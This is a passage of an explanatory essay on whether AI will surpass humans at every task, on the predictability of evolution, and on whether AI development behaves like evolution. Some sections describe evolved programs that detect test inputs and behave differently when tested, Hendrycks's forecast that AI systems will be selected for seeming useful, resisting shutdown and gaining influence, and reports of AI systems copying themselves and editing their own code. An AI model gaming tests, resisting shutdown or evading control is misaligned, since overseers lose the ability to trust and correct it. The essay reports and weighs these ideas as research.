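Hendrycks also thinks AI will pass quickly through the human level. Microprocessors switch between a million and a billion times faster than neurons. An AI that thought only a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a negotiation. He gives the example of Go, where programs struggled for a long time to compete with people and then quickly surpassed them. Machines can also cooperate on a larger scale. A person can maintain about 100 to 200 meaningful relationships,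 while an AI could maintain thousands or millions.

The figure of 11 days is too generous. Neurons are slow, but billions of them work at once, and Erdil estimates that one high-end chip has about the raw processing power of one brain. Speed also doesn't help with a task that the software can't do at all. The argument gives a good reason to expect AI to have large leads over humans on tasks it has already learned, but a weaker reason to expect it to learn every task.

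A different objection is that AI can't surpass humans by much because the world is hard to predict. Small errors in a weather forecast grow each day, so forecasting one more day ahead requires far more measurement, and greater intelligence might have diminishing returns in the same way. Sotala replies that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that humans are near it. *From AGI to ASI* also says AI is unlikely to stop at or near the human level, at least counting large groups of AI systems working together.

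People who build these systems have made similar forecasts. Lockwood, who has collected such predictions, quotes one from January 2025 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei thought that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Unlike "essentially any", this wording allows for exceptions. In 2026 Amodei said that AI able to do most or all jobs was probably much less than five years away, though it might take one to five years to spread through white-collar work.

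### Why developers would go after the remaining gaps

Even if machines could in principle learn everything, someone needs a reason to teach them. *From AGI to ASI* gives an economic one. If AI does most cognitive work cheaply, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate them grows. For example, if AI takes over nine hours of a ten-hour job for almost nothing, the remaining human hour accounts for nearly the whole cost, so a company that wants to save money will try to automate that hour too.

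Researchers are also making gaps in AI's abilities easier to find. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides human cognition into ten faculties and proposes testing AI on each, because a system that falls behind in even one would lack the generality of human intelligence. Developers can use the results to choose what to improve. Togelius reports that they are spending huge sums on teaching models to use graphical interfaces, though he wants them to work on something else. He expects models to become much better at spatial tasks soon, at least where the tasks are "economically relevant".

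That condition limits the argument, since nobody profits from fixing a weakness that costs nothing. The pressure to fix weaknesses should be strongest for skills that many employers pay for, and weak for skills that matter mainly to the people who have them. Spending money on a weakness also doesn't guarantee a fix, and only the record of past weaknesses can show how often it has worked.

### Superior at every task, with a jagged profile

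A system could beat people at everything and still have a jagged profile if it beat them by different margins at different tasks. *From AGI to ASI* accepts that capability profiles may be jagged relative to the human one, and that progress may be uneven.

The Algorithmic Bridge compares two drawings of the future. The writer Tomas Pueyo draws human ability as a circle and AI as an irregular blob inside it, which grows until it covers the circle and spreads far beyond. The data scientist Colin Fraser draws AI as a star whose spikes get longer as models improve, but the valleys between them stay deep, so parts of the circle remain uncovered. Fraser then redrew human ability as a star too, because it looks like a circle only to us.

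AI could surpass humans at everything even if its abilities remain uneven. If human abilities are drawn as a circle and AI's as a star, the star can cover the circle if its valleys move outwards far enough. That depends on whether AI's worst abilities improve along with its best.

An AI could do best at the tasks humans do worst, and worst at the ones they do best, and still surpass humans at everything. Suppose it scores 91, 95 and 99 on three tasks where humans score 90, 50 and 10. Its scores have a correlation of −1 with theirs, but it beats them on every task. The prediction that AI will be weak where humans are strong is therefore ambiguous. In this example, it is correct if "weak" means weak by the system's own standards, but wrong if it means worse than humans, which is the meaning that matters to someone hoping to keep a job.

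People might still catch some of the nine failures in a hundred on the easy task. *From AGI to ASI* discusses defining superintelligence as a system that does as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of humans, which would exclude such cases. It rejects this definition, partly because people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

### Comparative advantage

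Economists have a well-known reason why people might keep working even if machines were better at everything. David Ricardo used it in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trade with another that produces everything more cheaply. What matters is how much of one thing each party gives up to produce another. The party that gives up less has a comparative advantage. Suppose that a firm translates documents and answers customers' queries:

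| | Pages translated per hour | Queries answered per hour | Pages given up per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| Human | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The AI translates 30 times as fast as the human and answers queries three times as fast. Suppose the firm has one AI, one human and four queries to answer. If the AI answers them in 20 minutes and translates 40 pages in the rest of the hour, while the human translates two, the firm gets 42 pages. If the human spends the hour on the queries instead, the AI can translate for the whole hour and the firm gets 60 pages. The firm gains 18 pages by giving the queries to the human, even though the AI answers them faster.

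Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, and it does not require AI to be strong where humans are weak. System A's profile has almost the same shape as ours. If its scores were output per hour, it would produce about 1.06 times as much as a human on the easy task and four times as much on the hard one, so humans would have a comparative advantage in the easy task. Humans would have no comparative advantage only if a system were better than them by the same multiple at everything.

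Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the human can live on the proceeds. The firm gains because it has only one AI. If it could rent a second for three dollars an hour, the four queries would cost one dollar, and it would have no reason to pay a person more than that for an hour's work. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the queries would cost 25 cents after one year and about a tenth of a cent after five. Costs might fall more slowly if useful work came to need much larger models, or if other uses took up most of the new computing power.

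### What "everything" means

Togelius, who compares intelligences to arrows, doubts that any machine's will ever match ours exactly. This is weak evidence against the view that AI will inherit human abilities, since the two can overlap without matching exactly. It is even weaker evidence against the view that AI will surpass us at everything, because an arrow can point in a different direction from ours and still reach further along every axis. For example, the arrows for a human who scores 90, 50 and 10 and a system that scores 91, 95 and 99 point about 35 degrees apart, yet the system scores higher on every task. And even if progress in one direction does little for tasks in another, a company can work on several directions.

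Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale of intelligence also applies to the claim that AI will surpass humans at "everything", since someone has to list the tasks and decide how much each one counts. They write that one method might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible method might give a very different score. They also point out that humans would do badly on tasks chosen by dolphins.

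*From AGI to ASI* relies on the Legg–Hutter score, a formal measure named after the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It adds up a system's performance on every task that a computer could set, so nobody has to pick which tasks to include. Each task has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so a task with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. But K depends on the programming language, which someone has to choose. Most of these tasks would also interest nobody. The paper suggests that one could keep only those of current or future human interest, but that would require the list that Chilson and Schwitzgebel say nobody can draw up without arbitrary choices.

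Their point about weights doesn't apply to a system that is better at every task, because it would score higher under any weighting. But such a system becomes less likely as the list of tasks grows. Suppose that an AI has a 99.9 percent chance of beating humans at each of 10,000 tasks, and that the chances are independent. On average, it would lose at ten of them, and its chance of winning at all of them would be about one in 22,000. Forecasters who say "almost all" allow for this, but then the weights matter again, because the ten exceptions could be obscure puzzles or could include calming a frightened patient.

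## The case that evolution's products cannot be foreseen

The forecasts that AI will reverse, inherit or surpass human strengths all assume that the results of AI development can be predicted. Hoffman, who predicted the reversal, thought evolution was too chaotic to allow a more precise prediction. Biologists have argued for decades about whether evolution is predictable, using evidence from bacteria, fossils, equations and evolving computer programs. Whether AI development is the same kind of process as evolution is a separate question.

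People who call evolution unpredictable may be referring to chance mutation, contingency or chaos. Mutation is unpredictable because nobody knows which variant will arise next. With contingency, an accident sends history down one path instead of another. Chaos can make two almost identical populations diverge without any further accident. Each limits forecasting in a different way.

### Chance mutation

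*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) lists four basic evolutionary processes. Mutation and recombination, the reshuffling of genes, create new variants. Natural selection and genetic drift, which is random change in a variant's frequency, determine whether those variants spread or disappear. Only selection is deterministic, in the sense that it systematically favours variants that suit their environment. A particular mutation may have a physical cause, such as ultraviolet light hitting DNA, but no usable theory could track such events.

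Even a beneficial mutation can disappear by chance. Suppose carriers of a mutation leave 1.01 offspring on average and non-carriers leave one. The first carrier may easily leave none. If offspring numbers vary randomly around these averages (in a Poisson distribution), about 98 in 100 such mutations die out.

But the overall outcome can be predictable even when single events are random. Suppose this mutation occurs once in a million births, and a billion bacteria are born in a flask every day. About 1,000 new carriers then appear daily, and about 20 of them start lineages that last. We can predict that the mutation will spread, though not which cells will start those lineages. Chance mutation limits forecasts mainly when the mutation is so rare that it may take years to appear in a population, or when the order in which mutations arrive matters.

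### Chaos in one line of arithmetic

The logistic map, a simple model of a population that grows until crowding cuts it back, shows how chaos works. Each step replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x), where r is a growth rate. With r = 4 and a starting value of 0.3, the next values are 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. At some lower growth rates the sequence settles on a single number or repeats a short cycle, but at r = 4, for almost every starting point, it does neither.

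Nothing in this rule is random, so someone who knew the starting number exactly could calculate every later one. But a small error in the starting number doubles at each step, on average. An error of one in a million grows to more than a tenth of the whole range in about 17 steps, because 17 doublings multiply it by 131,072. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

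The doubling occurs because, if x is the square of the sine of an angle, the rule 4x(1 − x) doubles that angle and any error in it.

Yet mathematicians know exactly how often the sequence falls in each part of its range in the long run. For almost every starting point, the share of steps on which it is below x is (2/π) arcsin √x. About 20 percent of its values are therefore below 0.1, another 20 percent are above 0.9, and only 6 percent are between 0.45 and 0.55. A forecaster who cannot predict the value at step 1,000 can still give the right odds for it without measuring the starting number.

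### Evolution with many traits

Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, asked how often evolution behaves like this. If the best available form never changes, a population tends to improve until it reaches that form and then stays there, as the phrase "survival of the fittest" suggests. But selection is often frequency-dependent, meaning that a variant's success depends on what the rest of the population is like. A taste for a certain food is an advantage while few others share it, and a disadvantage once everyone does. As the population evolves, it changes the selection acting on it.

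This feedback makes it unreliable to forecast evolution by working out which form has the highest fitness and predicting that evolution will arrive there. In *Towards a mechanistic foundation of evolutionary theory*, Doebeli, Ispolatov and Simon (2017) argue that this method works only in the special case where each type's fitness stays constant while the population changes. In general, they argue, birth and death rates change after every birth and death, and no fixed measure of fitness keeps rising as the population evolves.

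Ispolatov and Doebeli's model follows one species with d traits, each measured from the value at which the environment can support the most individuals. A rare mutant spreads if it suffers less from competition than the existing type does, or if the environment can support more of its kind. The population moves, by small mutations, in the direction in which a mutant's advantage rises fastest. Each trait then changes according to the equation

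dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ + Σⱼₖ aᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ − xᵢ³

The left side is the speed at which trait i changes. The numbers b and a describe how selection on that trait depends on the current values of all the traits, singly and in pairs. For example, whether longer legs are an advantage may depend on how heavy the body is. The last term pulls extreme values back towards zero, with a strength that rises from 1 at a distance of 1 to 27 at a distance of 3. If the traits do not interact, the population always settles down.

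Nobody knows the values of a and b for a real species, so the researchers drew them at random from a bell curve centred on zero. They made 50 draws for each number of traits and usually followed each from four starting points. To find out whether a path was chaotic, they repeatedly nudged the population by a tiny amount and compared the nudged path with the original a short time τ later. This gave them the Lyapunov exponent:

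λ = (1/τ) × ln(gap after time τ ÷ gap at the start)

The gap between the two paths grows exponentially when λ is positive and shrinks when it is negative. For the logistic map at r = 4, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step. The researchers classed a path as chaotic if its average λ was above 0.1, as settling at an equilibrium if it was below −0.1, and as a regular or nearly regular cycle if in between.

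The share of chaotic paths grew with the number of traits. Chaos appeared in a significant fraction of cases at about 15 traits and was the most common outcome from about 35. Above 75 traits, almost all paths were chaotic. The pattern remained when the researchers scaled the interactions down to keep their total strength constant, so stronger interactions do not fully explain it.

Their explanation is that an equilibrium can hold a population only if it pulls the population back from every direction. They estimate that each direction has about a 0.85 probability of being stable. If the directions are independent, the probability that all of them are stable is 9 percent with 15 traits, but only about five in a million with 75. This argument works better as an intuition than as a calculation, because the formula they build on it assumes 3d possible equilibria, whereas d equations of this kind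 can have as many as 3ᵈ. The simulations are stronger evidence.

As with the logistic map, some long-run facts stayed predictable. When there were many traits, the chaotic paths covered nearly all the available range, but the share of time a trait spent at each value followed the same three-peaked curve whatever random numbers the researchers drew.

### How far the chaos result reaches

The model assumes a constant environment and a single species whose members are all alike, with small mutations that are equally common in every trait. Ispolatov and Doebeli argue that it is still very general, because any smooth model of competition takes roughly this form when simplified. Since nearly all such models with many traits are chaotic, they infer that a realistic one probably is too. That follows only if real organisms resemble randomly chosen models. A clock keeps time even though almost no random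 arrangement of gears would. Ispolatov and Doebeli also acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on how many traits affect competition in real species, though the complexity of even a bacterium's metabolism suggests that the number is large.

Chaos in the whole system can also take a long time to show up in any one trait. In an example with 150 traits, two populations started 0.001 apart. In the two traits the researchers plotted, the populations looked identical for a long time before they separated, because the gap grows in only a small fraction of the possible directions. Someone forecasting a single trait might have succeeded for much of that time.

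*Individual-Based models for adaptive diversification in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (Ispolatov, Madhok and Doebeli, 2015), a later study by the same group, tested what happens when a species can split. It replaced the single moving point with a cloud of individuals that are born, reproduce and die. The cloud could follow the same complicated paths, so the paths are not an artefact of treating a population as a point. But if similar individuals competed strongly enough, the cloud split into separate types.

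Evolution may become less irregular when a community is crowded. Doebeli and Ispolatov (2017), in *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces*, varied the number of types that could coexist. Evolution was most often irregular at intermediate numbers. When a community held nearly as many types as it had room for, it almost always settled, because each type's neighbours already occupied every nearby niche. In one example with three traits, there was room for about 30 types. When the researchers allowed only 12, all of them kept evolving irregularly. When they let the community fill up, evolution became about 60 times slower and moved towards an equilibrium.

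This is the main known limit on the chaos result, but it may not apply to complicated organisms. The researchers tested the limit with two to four traits, and the number of types needed to fill a community grows exponentially with the number of traits, so a community whose members differ in dozens of traits might never fill up. They also suggest that an innovation that opens up a new kind of trait, as flight did for birds, could set off another burst of change.

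Chaos can also arise when only one trait is evolving. Gilpin and Feldman (2017), in *A phase transition induces chaos in a predator-prey ecosystem*, modelled one predator and one prey species, with a single evolving trait in the prey. Both populations rose and fell in regular cycles when the trait evolved slowly, but the cycles became chaotic when it evolved about as fast as the populations changed. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many traits are involved and how fast evolution is compared with everything else that is changing.

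### When frequency dependence helps the forecaster

Frequency dependence causes the chaos in Ispolatov and Doebeli's model, but a moderate amount of it can make evolution easier to predict. In *Frequency dependence and the predictability of evolution in a changing environment*, Chevin, Gompert and Nosil (2021) studied populations with two variants of one gene, in which the rarer variant has the advantage. They measured the strength of this effect by D, the change in a variant's frequency over one generation divided by that frequency's distance from equilibrium.

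Suppose a variant is 10 percentage points more common than its equilibrium frequency. If D is −0.5, the excess falls to 5 points in the next generation and 2.5 in the one after. If D is −1.8, the variant overshoots to 8 points below equilibrium, swings back to 6.4 above it, and gradually settles at equilibrium. If D is below −2, the swings grow until they reach a regular cycle. If D is far below −2, they become chaotic.

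Real environments also push frequencies up and down at random. Without frequency dependence, the change in one generation doesn't help predict the change in the next, but with it, a rise tends to be followed by a fall. When D is between 0 and −2, the previous change explains about D²/4 of the variation in the next, which is 81 percent when D is −1.8. In simulations with regular seasons, populations with slightly different starting points followed almost the same course until D reached about −3.5, beyond which their courses suddenly had almost nothing in common.

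The researchers calculated D for four real cases. It was −0.23 in a wild plant, −0.27 in laboratory fruit flies, −0.95 in damselflies and −1.06 in stick insects, so no case was close to chaos, though none was highly predictable from this effect alone. By the same formula, the previous change would explain 28 percent of the variation in the next change in the stick insects and about 1 percent in the plant. The cases cover only a few distinct forms over short periods, from three or four generations in the fruit flies to 20 years in the plant, so they don't show whether dozens of interacting traits would behave chaotically over many thousands of generations.

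### Replaying life's tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould based his case for unpredictability on history. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He doubted that "anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again", even in a million replays.

Gould described the experiment in two ways, one in which the replay starts from exactly the same conditions and one in which something small is different at the start. Blount and colleagues point out that biologists have therefore tested two ideas under the name of contingency. One is that identical populations can end up different, and the other is that an outcome depends on the particular history that led to it. They think both arise because evolution can take several paths from the same place, with chance events influencing which one it takes.

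Contingency arises when mutations affect one another's usefulness. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) explains that if every mutation had the same effect regardless of the others, earlier mutations would not influence which later ones succeeded. Suppose mutations A and B are each helpful alone but harmful together. Whichever one a population happens to get first will keep the other from spreading, so a single accident can make two identical populations permanently different. This differs from chaos because there are only two possible outcomes, and a biologist who understood the mutations could list both in advance and perhaps give the odds.

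Gould thought nobody could carry out his experiment, but Richard Lenski had already started a small version of it. In 1988 he founded 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical conditions, with a limited supply of glucose as food. The liquid they grew in also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Lenski's team regularly froze samples so they could later revive a population from any stage of its history and let it evolve again.

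After about 15 years and more than 30,000 generations, one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to live on citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was still the only one after 30 years. The ability probably needed either one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or a fairly ordinary mutation that worked only in a cell that already had certain other mutations.

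Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by reviving frozen bacteria from different stages of the successful population. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations evolved the ability to use citrate significantly more often. The researchers concluded that at least one preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000. The outcome therefore depended on history, and nobody looking at the 12 flasks in 1988 could have known which population would evolve the ability.

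The new ability changed how the population evolved afterwards. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) describes how citrate users and non-users lived side by side for more than 10,000 generations. The non-users survived on glucose and on substances that the citrate users released. Frequency dependence maintained both types, but the non-users eventually died out. None of the other 11 populations had this history.

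### How much the citrate case proves

One success in 12 populations is weak evidence of how likely the breakthrough was. Statistically, it is compatible with a chance of less than 1 percent per population or of more than 35 percent. The odds also depend on the conditions, since the ability to use citrate is rare in Lenski's flasks but common when selection for it is strong and direct. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, say that the other populations' failure to evolve the ability gives an impression of contingency. In 2016 their group grew bacteria with citrate and little or nothing else to eat, and reported 46 independent citrate-using strains, some with the first necessary mutations after as few as 12 generations.

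The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010), writing in *Evolution*, makes a broader objection. He accepts that the mutations in Lenski's experiment depended on luck, but thinks this is "of only parochial relevance". Most other microorganisms can use citrate, and some wild *E. coli* can too, thanks to small rings of DNA called plasmids. If one lineage misses an opportunity, another will probably take it. His point is a good one if the question is whether some microbe will eat the citrate, but it doesn't help predict what a particular population will do.

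Lenski's populations also had much in common. All 12 adapted to their flasks and came to outgrow their ancestor. In a review of many such experiments, Blount and colleagues found that separate populations often change in parallel. Overall fitness is the most repeatable, the traits that produce it are less so, and the genetic changes vary most. Populations often change in the same genes but rarely by the same mutations.

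Other experiments fit this pattern. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) reports that the viruses' earlier history affected how their genes evolved but not how their traits did. Evolution can still be both repeatable and contingent. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) reports extreme parallelism alongside frequent contingency, meaning that a mutation's benefit depended on earlier mutations. If the same first mutation nearly always occurs, the later ones that depend on it can also be repeatable.

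### Surprises in digital evolution

Evolution has produced unexpected results even inside a computer, where people write all of its rules and it should be easiest to predict. Programs or simulated creatures are copied with random changes, and those that score best on some measure leave the most copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of cases in which the results surprised the people who had set up the experiments.

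In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground. He scored each one by its average speed over ten simulated seconds, expecting legs or snake-like wriggling. Instead the creatures evolved to be tall and stiff and fell over, which gave them a high speed during the test. Some added a somersault to travel further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

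Another team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they evolved a large collection of simulated gaits. They looked for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk if no foot ever touched the ground, but in one evolved gait it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Charles Ofria, who studies evolving computer programs, wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from getting faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested it in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When he varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped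 up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by comparing each program's speed with that of its ancestors while it ran.

These cases prove that a simple rule for selection can have results its author did not foresee, but they don't show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection, which left out runs that went as expected. In most of the stories, the designers would have been right to predict that scores would rise, but they were wrong about how.

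Some surprises might also have been avoidable. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved robots with two wheels and two light sensors to drive towards a lamp. They wondered whether evolution would find the textbook design, in which each sensor controls the opposite wheel and the robot steers smoothly. Many robots instead reached the lamp by spinning in loops. The researchers later found that a huge range of settings produces spinning, while the textbook design needs a delicate balance. Spinning also worked better at high speeds. Someone who had surveyed the possible settings first could have predicted the spinning. But such a survey may be impractical in larger systems, and computer scientists have proved that for many programs there is no general way to learn the result without running them.

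### Convergence

Separate lineages often arrive at the same solution, which biologists call convergence. This would rarely happen if accidents decided everything. Sharks, dolphins and extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all have streamlined bodies, although their ancestors had very different shapes. Water resists every swimmer in the same way, and only a few shapes keep that resistance low.

Another example is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses light onto a sensitive layer. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved it separately, and Conway Morris mentions that a group of single-celled organisms called warnowiids also has a camera-like eye. One relative of the warnowiids lives inside worms and has come to resemble a tapeworm, with attachment structures and a segmented body, although it isn't an animal. He also reports that flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the group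 of dinosaurs that includes birds. From many such cases he concludes that evolution has surprisingly few options. He thinks that something very like a human was inevitable, the opposite of Gould's view.

These examples are impressive, but they don't show how common convergence is, because people notice the cases that fit. Narayanan found the same weakness in Moravec's paradox. Nobody keeps a matching list of opportunities that only one lineage took, or that none did. Blount and colleagues say that how often convergence happens is hard to measure, and they give a counterexample. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both live by digging grubs out of dead wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak, while the aye-aye gnaws with its teeth and pulls the grubs out with a long, thin finger.

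Their review suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Closely related lineages, which share most of their genes and ways of developing, tend to respond alike to the same conditions, and different responses become more likely as lineages diverge. Convergence between distant relatives is therefore most likely where physics leaves few workable designs, as it does for fast swimmers. Humans are a much harder case, because evolution has produced us only once and nobody knows how many other ways there are to be an intelligent animal.

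### Which features of an outcome can be forecast

The safest forecasts are about whatever selection directly rewards. If conditions stay the same and useful variants keep arising, performance will probably improve, as it did in all of Lenski's populations. In Tierra, Thomas Ray's system of evolving computer programs, the only selection pressure was for rapid copying, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013). The programs became shorter and shorter because a short program takes less time to copy. That was easy to predict, but it would have been much harder to predict that some programs would become shorter still by running their neighbours' copying instructions.

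Forecasters can sometimes predict a particular feature if the problem has few solutions. Fortuna and colleagues recall that Charles Darwin received an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the bottom of a very long tube. He inferred that a moth must exist with a tongue long enough to reach it, and in 1903 naturalists found one. Darwin could predict the tongue because he already had the flower it had to fit. Fortuna and colleagues consider such cases exceptional, since most species evolve in response to many others at once.

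Where evolution is chaotic, forecasts of a specific state have a limited range. More accurate measurement extends that range, but each further step requires as much improvement as the last, as the logistic map shows. Forecasts of long-run frequencies can still work if the rules stay the same. That condition is hard to meet in biology, because a new ability such as eating citrate can change which organisms compete with each other, and the old frequencies may then be no guide.

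Forecasts are least reliable about the route evolution will take, such as which mutations will occur and in what order, and about when a rare innovation will appear. They are also unreliable about abilities that selection did not act on. Blount and colleagues report that populations that are equally fit in the environment where they evolved often perform differently in another, so a difference between two of Lenski's populations might go unnoticed for years until researchers changed their food.

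## Is AI development the kind of evolution that cannot be foreseen?

If AI development is a kind of evolution, a forecaster needs to know who or what selects AI systems, and for which traits. Since 2023, some writers have argued that competition between companies already puts AI under natural selection, while others think people are still breeding AI much as they breed dogs. Both sides use evolution to make predictions, and neither says evolution makes AI wholly unforeseeable.

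### Competition between developers

Hendrycks thinks people can predict the nature of AI systems that nobody has designed yet, just as they predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity. He argues that if AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, evolutionary theory should reveal some basic traits of future systems.

Inheritance looks like the hardest condition to meet, since companies often train a new model from scratch. Hendrycks replies that they still reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before, and imitate rivals. He relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes and requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. If successors inherit the trait unchanged, it says:

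change in average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait in each version, w is the number of successors that version has, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov, is positive when versions with more of the trait have more successors. Suppose one chatbot is flattering (z = 1) and another is blunt (z = 0). If three later products imitate the first and one imitates the second, the covariance is 0.5 and the average number of successors is 2, so average flattery rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75.

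The result is the same whether customers, a company or a government decided which chatbot to imitate. Hendrycks likewise sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection. A company that picks the version most likely to keep it in business is responding to competitive pressure, so he thinks nearly all industrial AI development can count as natural selection.

But the equation can't forecast anything until someone supplies w, the number of successors each version will have. To fill this gap, Hendrycks lists traits that he expects to help systems spread, including being useful, merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence and resources. These are coarse forecasts about behaviour, and we can infer little from them about which tasks a system will do well.

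### Humans as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that Hendrycks's conclusions follow. Dog breeding also meets those conditions, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. They argue that the important factor is who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided what to build and release, not because GPT-4 copied itself with slight changes and competed in the wild.

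They also argue that AI development differs from typical biological evolution because companies borrow from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers can replace a whole design at once. This makes it risky to apply biological models directly. For example, the model in which Ispolatov and Doebeli found chaos assumes that mutations are small and equally common in every trait.

Competition also doesn't always push in the direction Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators punished them for accidents. A forecaster could have predicted the direction of change only by knowing what passengers and regulators wanted.

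But domestication doesn't make everything foreseeable. Boudry and Friederich say no one can predict exactly which selection pressures will shape future AI, since those depend on regulations, safety rules and consumers. They also compare AI developers, who don't fully understand how their models work, to farmers before modern genetics. Those farmers knew which traits they wanted but sometimes bred poisonous potatoes.

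Competition limits a breeder's choices, as Hendrycks argues, but those choices still affect the result, as Boudry and Friederich argue. For a forecaster, whether anyone can find out the selection criteria in advance matters more than which of them is using the word "natural" correctly. The criteria are usually easier to find out when people have written them down.

### How near is an ecosystem?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. Their breeder scenario is close to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from open environments and "control erodes" (abstract, reprinted by The Living Library). They argue that current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario.

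In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the argument that many people now select AI systems for different traits. A company may select for docility, while the platforms that use its model select for engagement and criminals select for skill at attacking. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, only with many breeders. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different aims produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that all AI will evolve into one selfish type.

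His reply works better against the prediction that AI will be selfish than against the claim that its development is unpredictable. One breeder could tell us what next year's puppies should look like. But if thousands of breeders kept adjusting to one another, the mix of dogs a century later would be much harder to predict, even though a person chose every mating.

Another reason is the trait being selected. Breeding cows to give more milk does not make them harder to manage, but HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that selecting AI for cognitive ability may weaken human control. Breeding could then turn into an ecosystem without anyone intending it. Boudry answers that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that ability and control can go together,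 but it is weak evidence about systems that can write and run software, because a chess program only plays chess.

In July, Boudry and the three researchers debated in the same journal how close uncontrolled AI evolution is. Boudry agreed that it would be dangerous but called their view of how near it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists caveats from their April paper, including that self-improving systems mostly stay in closed test environments under human oversight.

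Copying alone is not enough for evolution, because the copies must also vary and pass on differences that affect how well they spread. The reply also appeals to the precautionary principle and to the shared intuition of several experts. Those may be good reasons to act early, but forecasters can't use them to predict when an ecosystem will appear.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking whether a system can create new instances, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, how variation arises, what selects among the variants, and what outside resources the system can reach. These checks would help show when evolution is under way. But Rana and Singh count both benchmarks and evasion as sources of selection, so a forecaster would still need to ask who sets the criteria.

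### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. These agents use a language model to read, write and run code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent and ran 80 rounds. In each round, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent analysed the record of its test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the resulting agent could still edit code, it joined the archive.

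The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language model inside the agents did not change. The gains came from features such as a more precise editing tool, and from making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best one.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see Zhang and colleagues' system as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the tests that determine which agents do well. The system's design supports Boudry's view, since Zhang and colleagues also fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not change those rules.

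Newer systems relax some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. But if people still set the tests, the target is known. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tests evolve along with the agents in future work, which would be a bigger change.

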